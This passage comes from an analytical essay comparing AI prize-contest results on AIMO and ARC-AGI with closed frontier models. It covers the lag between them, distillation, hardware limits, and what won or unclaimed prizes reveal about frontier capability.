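For the olympiad problems, the final model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each later round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight written criticisms of that proof and wrote a new version for every pair, or 512 in all. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. At the limit, it would have written about 8,000 proofs for one problem and, if every proof got 64 checks, made more than half a million checks, whereas Nitarach's contest program made eight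 attempts.

The model is also far too big for a contest machine. Its roughly 670 billion parameters would take up about 250 gigabytes even at the three bits per parameter that Frieder used for much of a smaller model, and AIMO's third-round machine had 80 gigabytes of memory. So the weights for a gold-medal system existed four months after the closed result, but nobody could have run it on Kaggle.

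Smaller models have since narrowed this difference. NVIDIA claimed IMO gold for a 30-billion-parameter model that fits in an H100's memory. A model that fits may still not finish in time, however, and NVIDIA's official gold in 2026 took thousands of times as much computing power per problem as AIMO allowed.

No entry allowed under contest rules seems to have produced proofs at IMO gold level by early December 2026, more than 16 months after a closed model did. But AIMO's first three rounds didn't require proofs, so the lag for IMO gold under contest rules is unknown and may be shorter than 16 months.

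### Two scores on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI-2 results show how far a contest entry itself trailed the frontier. The first closed system known to pass 54% was Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software, by 5 December 2025. The next contest closed on 2 November 2026 with a winning score of 91.25%. The lag at 54% was therefore at most about eleven months, and probably less, because contestants likely passed 54% well before the deadline. Part of the lag was also due to the contest schedule, since the 2025 contest had closed a month before the closed system's result.

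At 24%, the order was reversed. NVARC reached that score by 3 November 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November and scored 31%. The lag was minus 15 days if one counts only closed models working without extra software. Either figure would be a poor estimate of the lag for AI in general.

The difference between private and semi-private tasks matters more at 24%, where NVARC had almost nothing to spare, than at 54%.

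### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer collects questions, has a stronger model answer them, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. In mathematics, a program can do much of the filtering by comparing final answers. NemoSkills' winning AIMO entry was trained this way on the outputs of two larger open-weight models.

Distillation can greatly reduce the computing power needed to run a capability. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on reasoning generated by the far larger DeepSeek-R1. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in figures collected by Epoch AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from seven months earlier, scored 60%. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) lists the small model among the three highest-ranked in AIMO's third round.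 This ranking is surprising because the larger model did much better in Nitarach's tests.

The teachers in these examples are open-weight models, whose developers generally allow distillation. Distilling a closed model is more contentious. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Those three companies make many of the open-weight models that contestants use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors, though distillation is not in itself illegal.

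Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view fits the public evidence better. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight developers have increased their training compute about as fast as closed ones. Shao and colleagues describe training that relied on DeepSeek's own models and on mathematicians' grades, although the base model could have learned from other companies' outputs. No one can tell how much distillation shortens the lag without knowing what each company trained on.

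Distillation also can't start until outsiders can use the stronger model. A company that keeps a model internal therefore delays its imitators, and one that sells access to a model but hides the model's reasoning gives them less to learn from.

### What distorts the lag

Unreleased models make the lag look shorter than it is, because outsiders measure it from too late a date. For the 2025 IMO, the lag can be measured from July, when the companies announced what their internal models could do. Without those announcements, observers might have measured it from when ordinary customers could get similar results, which *Escaping the Cognitive Well* suggests was around February 2026. DeepSeek's model would then have seemed three months ahead of the frontier.

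Tuning an entry to one contest makes the lag look even shorter. NVARC's small puzzle-solving model had matched the frontier on one test but still lagged far behind it in general ability.

Models with equal scores can also differ in reliability. Štefánik and colleagues turn olympiad problems into short programs so they can change the numbers, such as a triangle's side lengths, and calculate the new answer. They report that such changes can consistently cause errors in strong models, including versions of Qwen, GPT and Gemini. Closed models are therefore vulnerable to these changes too, but a heavily tuned contest entry may be more so.

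Hardware limits can make open-weight models look further behind the frontier than they are. A model may be able to reach a score months before any team can get it to do so within a few hours on a small machine. Organisers also change the machines. ARC Prize doubled its computing allowance between 2024 and 2025, so part of any improvement between those years may come from the extra computing alone.

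These errors don't reliably cancel out. On ARC-AGI-2, specialisation had a larger effect than the hardware limits in 2025, but for olympiad proofs the hardware limits probably matter more. Giving separate dates for the closed system, the open weights and the contest entry is safer than combining them into a single number.

### When a capability reaches ordinary users

The lag is most useful for estimating when people outside the big companies will be able to do something that only a closed model can do today. Contest entries are good evidence for this because anyone can download the winning program and run it on a machine that rents for tens of dollars a day.

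The nearest estimate for general use comes from Epoch AI's August 2025 study of models that fit on one gaming graphics card. The best of these models matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. The study used the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has just under 30 gibibytes of usable memory. That is enough for a model with 40 billion parameters at four bits each, a short conversation and other software.

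The lag was between six and seven and a half months on three sets of benchmark scores, but more than twelve months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warns that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be closer to the LM Arena figure. A 20,000-token chain of reasoning would also need about 15 gibibytes of memory instead of 7, leaving room only for a smaller model. Contest machines have more memory than a gaming card, but entrants face strict time limits that home users don't.

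Cybersecurity shows why such a forecast might be useful. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in capability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Adding AISI's figure of four to seven months for the open-weight lag would have predicted a comparable open-weight model between August and November. In October, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, so the forecast was roughly right.

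That month Epoch also reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who can afford that can also rent a large machine, so defenders should assume attackers have the capability from the day the weights are released. A school or small clinic that wants to run AI on its own computer has to wait until the capability fits on one, so the date of a contest entry is more informative for it.

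## How far prize results can bound frontier capability

People have to interpret a prize result on the day it appears, but nobody can measure how long a lag is until the slower side has caught up. They want to know how well the best existing AI could do on the same problems. Allowing for some luck, the winning score sets a minimum for that performance but no maximum.

Let P be the best score achieved under the contest rules, and let F be the best score any existing AI system could reach on the same problems. The capability gap is F − P, but the contest measures only P.

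### What a winning score guarantees

Frontier capability can't be lower than the winning prize score, because the winning entry is itself an existing AI system. The publication rules also let frontier developers use that system. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions of the 2026 ARC Prize are open source and run offline, so OpenAI or Anthropic could download Yi-Chia Chen's program and get about 91% on ARC-AGI-2, whatever their own models can do.

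A winning score is partly luck and would vary between runs. When many teams run near-copies of one program, as in AIMO's third round, the top score can be several problems higher than the program usually gets. The winning program's average over several reruns, or its score on new problems, is a safer minimum estimate of frontier capability.

Luck is a less likely explanation for Chen's result. A score of 91.25% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and three other teams also scored above 85%. F on ARC-AGI-2 was therefore very probably at least in the high eighties by November 2026.

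### Specialised winners

F covers every kind of AI system, including programs that can do only one thing. The best general model can't score above F, but it may score above or below P.

CompressARC, which took third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, is an extreme case. According to ARC Prize, it has only 76,000 parameters and no prior training. It starts from random values for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming card, and gives one answer. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as putting GPT-4o at 5% on that benchmark. CompressARC's score is a valid minimum for F, but it would have been a poor estimate of what GPT-4o could do.

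A specialised system's score may not hold up if the scoring method changes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that Stochastic Goose won a contest on three private games in July and August 2025 by completing 18 levels. Its developer, Dries Smit, explains in an interview by Tim Scarfe that it relied on brute force, searching only among actions that changed the screen. Its performance collapsed once the organisers began scoring efficiency.

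The new formula heavily penalizes that approach. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) gives the score for a level as (h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the program took, with a cap of 1.15. A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted in proportion to its number, so later levels count for more.

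The distinction between general and specialised systems is less sharp for models that can use a computer. A coding agent with internet access could download a published winning entry and run it, and so match P even if it could not solve any of the puzzles itself.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

If somebody wins a prize for scoring 85%, at least one system has reached 85%. If nobody wins it, no eligible entry has reached 85%, but closed systems may have. When grand prizes went unclaimed, closed systems had reached the required score in some cases and not in others.

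In 2024, ARC Prize closed submissions on 11 November, announced the winners on 6 December and published o3-preview's score of 87.5% on 20 December. No closed system is known to have passed 85% while the contest was open, but the organisers' conclusion that no solution yet existed was out of date two weeks later.

The unclaimed prize of 2025 was a better guide to frontier capability because, as far as outsiders know, nobody had the capability it required. ARC-AGI-2 was new, and the best closed systems had reached only about 54% on it a month after the contest closed.

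ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of prize results understating frontier capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games on 3 September 2026, when contestants still had two months to enter. The $700,000 grand prize was still unclaimed in December.

AIMO's $5 million grand prize remains unclaimed, even though OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 and NVIDIA's open system did so in July 2026. The lack of a winner therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on capability, even for open models, because winning also depends on where a system competes.

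### The cases together

The table compares the best contest entries with the highest known scores from closed models. It leaves out the programming contests and First Proof, where no contest-legal entry competed.

| When | Contest | Best contest entry | Best known closed score | Same problems? | Leader and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | 87.5% (o3-preview) | No | Closed, 34 points |
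| March 2025 | AIMO, second round | 34 of 50 | 47 of 50 (o3-preview) | Yes | Closed, 13 problems |
| July 2025 | AIMO grand prize | None at gold level | 35 of 42 at the IMO | No | Closed, size unknown |
| August 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 preview | 12.58% | None known | – | Unknown |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 17.6% (GPT-5.1) | No | Contest, 6 points |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | No | Closed, 30 points |
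| April 2026 | AIMO, third round | 46 of 50 (unofficial) | None known | – | Unknown |
| June 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, first milestone | 1.21% | 0.51% | No | Contest, under 1 point |
| July 2026 | AIMO grand prize | 30 of 42 (open system, but over contest hardware limits) | 42 of 42 at the IMO | Yes | Closed, 12 points |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 85.0% (GPT-5.5, by May) | No | Unclear |
| November–December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | No | Closed, 27 points |

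Only the March 2025 row is close to a fair comparison, because both sides were tested on the same hidden problems and the organisers reran the contest entries on larger machines.

The ARC-AGI-1 and final ARC-AGI-3 rows are good evidence that closed systems were ahead. In both, the organisers tested the closed models themselves, and differences between the task sets can't easily explain such large gaps. The rows are weaker evidence of how large the lead was, because the closed systems had far more computing power.

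In the July 2026 row, both sides attempted the same problems, but IMO officials marked NVIDIA's proofs, while the companies or other outsiders arranged the marking of the closed models' proofs. NVIDIA's run also broke the contest's hardware limits, so 30 is not a value of P.

Contest entries lead in two rows, but both leads depend on comparing them with models working alone. Banwait reports that The Duck, which won the June milestone, scored 1.21%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. But Banwait also lists a self-reported 36.1% on the public games for a system that the company Symbolica built on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Closed models with good software may well have been ahead of The Duck all along.

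Scores this low are easier to interpret as levels completed. In a seven-level game, the level weights add up to 28, so a program that completes only the first level, at the human pace, scores 1/28, or about 3.6%. If every game had seven levels, a program could score 1.21% by completing only the first level at that pace in about a third of the games, and 0.43% by doing so in about an eighth.

In the November 2026 row for ARC-AGI-2, the closed score is about six months older than the contest result, so the apparent six-point lead means little. The 46 for AIMO's third round comes from Nitarach and from Wizwand's *AIMO*, a page that collects benchmark results. Neither source is official.

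### Closed scores are minimums too

The best known closed score can be far below F. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's own test and 85.1% inside NVIDIA's software, which has the AI build and test a working model of each game. Using 13.3% as an estimate of F would have been more than 70 points too low, since the same model got both scores.

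Prize results can also mislead about what contestants could have done. Banwait and Frieder both built ARC-AGI-3 entries on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and had nine hours on the same type of graphics card. Banwait's entry scored 16.53% on the hidden games, and Frieder's scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder also trained the model further, so software doesn't explain the whole difference. But if only Banwait had entered, an observer might easily have concluded that the model was too weak for these games.

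F is known exactly only when some system gets full marks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, and no system can do better, so F is 100% for those games. The score doesn't show how much harder a game Astra could have handled.

### Conditions for a tighter bound

We could learn more about frontier capability from a contest if its organisers ran closed models on the prize problems themselves. Testing on similar problems isn't enough. Banwait's system averaged 59.4% in one pass through the public games but 16.53% on the hidden ones. The two figures use slightly different formulas, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 43 points. The developer of the third-place milestone entry also told ARC Prize that tests on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard scores.

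Testing closed models on the prize problems would expose the problems to the companies that run those models. An organiser could avoid most of the harm by waiting until the contest ends to test the models, then retiring the problems. This requires a new set of problems each year, which is a lot of work for a benchmark of hand-made games but fairly little for a 50-question mathematics contest.

The organiser would also have to state the cost and test more than one budget. A single expensive run shows that a score is possible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending. Runs at several budgets, starting with the contest's own, would show how much of the gap disappears when both sides spend the same. AIMO came close to this by testing o3-preview at three settings.

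Closed models would need to be eligible for testing, though not necessarily for prizes. To find F, the test would also have to include internal models. This depends on the developers' consent. Developers could supply their own software around the model, as contestants do, if they finalized it before seeing the problems.

Finally, the organiser would have to report every run, including failures. A reader who sees only the best of an unknown number of attempts, as with some of OpenAI's First Proof answers, can't work out how often the system succeeds.

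No contest has met all these conditions. AIMO's 2025 test met most of them, but for only one developer's model. Even a perfect test would show only what the tested systems did with the software they were given, so it would raise the minimum for F without setting a true maximum. But if every leading developer entered its best system, a much higher F would be implausible.

### The case for measuring ability per dollar

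Contest organisers can reply that F is the wrong thing to measure. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes intelligence as partly a matter of solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". On that view, a closed system that spends thousands of dollars on a puzzle hasn't beaten a contest entry that spends 20 cents, because it has done something different and less interesting.

This argument is strong when extra spending improves results only slightly. ARC Prize describes one puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the slower Deep Think version used 138,000, or about 1,400 times as many. Programs that avoid such waste have an advantage under a spending limit.

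Contests also produce methods that other people can reuse, whereas a closed system's score may reveal nothing about how the system works. ARC Prize's 2026 paper track drew 708 submissions, up from 90 the year before, according to Faisal. Alexis Fox and colleagues won it with a method that lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

However, efficiency is hard to put into one number. In late 2025 NVARC scored about 120 points for each dollar spent per task, and Gemini 3 Pro about 38. By that measure, a program that solved 1% of the tasks for a hundredth of a cent each would easily beat both. It is more sensible to compare scores within a fixed budget. NVARC may well have been the best system in the world at 20 cents a task, even after Gemini 3 Pro scored higher at 81 cents.

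Cost depends on what one counts. ARC Prize paid the people who tested its games about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimates that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents a game if bought as electricity, about 19,000 times less. The contest figures exclude the cost of training the models.

A higher score does not always cost more. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% cost about $19,000, while its 62.7% in the standard harness cost about $26,000.

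Whether P or F is the better measure depends on who is using it. A hospital choosing software for its own computers should look at P. A government worried about what a rich company or a hostile state could do should look at F, because either could afford the higher cost. Costs also fall quickly, as they did in the year after o3-preview, so a result that is expensive now can often be matched cheaply later.

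### From contest scores to research

Even a good estimate of F on contest problems would not show what AI can do in research. In August 2025, after the two gold-medal scores at the IMO, Kevin Buzzard thought AI was still far from proving the Riemann hypothesis, which some people were suggesting would be next. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude.

Buzzard had good reasons for doubt at the time. The IMO problems that AI had solved were the easier ones, which Epoch AI described that month as having a "just do what's obvious" style. Epoch's writer had also tried the public version of Deep Think six times on an older IMO problem that seemed to need creativity, and it failed every time.

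The gold medals did not show that AI could do major research, and the later proof doesn't change that. They also gave no reason to think such research was many years away, an easy inference that turned out to be badly wrong. Similarly, a proof of one famous conjecture doesn't mean that AI can prove most open ones. A month before that proof, GPT-6 Astra had solved only 3% of the open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test.

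ARC Prize made a similar misjudgment in December 2025, when it described machines that adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. A year later, Faisal reports, the organisers argued that the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, both drew on the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration.

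The organisers may be right about the shared abilities, but the scores would have predicted the proofs poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved open problems in mathematics when it scored 7.78% on the semi-private games, so a low contest score does not rule out research ability. ARC Prize evidently still sees something missing, since its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

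### Prizes as warning signs

When NVIDIA announced its team's win in the 2025 ARC contest, it described the contest as a "real-time pulse check" on progress towards artificial general intelligence. The winning system was a 4-billion-parameter puzzle solver, so the contest was a poor check on general ability that year. The contest's organiser, ARC Prize, also published recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan in March 2025.

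An unclaimed prize is reassuring only to the extent that developers with capable systems would have entered. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some closed system can already pass the threshold. If one exists, its developer will probably stay out, so assume a 90% chance that the prize goes unclaimed. If none exists, assume the prize is certain to go unclaimed. If nobody wins, the forecaster should lower the estimate from 50% to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%.

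If developers entered whenever they could win, and a capable system left the prize unclaimed only 10% of the time, an unclaimed prize would lower the estimated probability that such a system exists to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an unclaimed prize offers almost no reassurance when frontier developers don't enter.

A prize that somebody wins is much more informative than one that nobody wins, but it is a late warning. A government concerned with misuse by small groups needs to know when the prize was won, but one that wants to know when the capability first existed may find out months too late.

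A warning sign works better if it is defined as a score on a named set of problems, and if any system that reaches the score counts, whether or not it is eligible for the prize. A rule to act when someone wins the ARC Grand Prize would have worked badly in 2026, because ARC Prize had promised to award the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize that year whatever the top score. The same rule for AIMO's grand prize would still not have been triggered, despite several gold-medal systems. A separate warning sign can cover the first eligible entry to reach the score.

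Extrapolating from low scores can also mislead forecasters. Chollet noted that language models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. At that pace they would have needed another 64 years to reach 85%, but o3-preview passed that score in the same year that GPT-4o scored 5%. Closed models rose just as abruptly on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026, and an annual contest would have shown the change only after it had happened.
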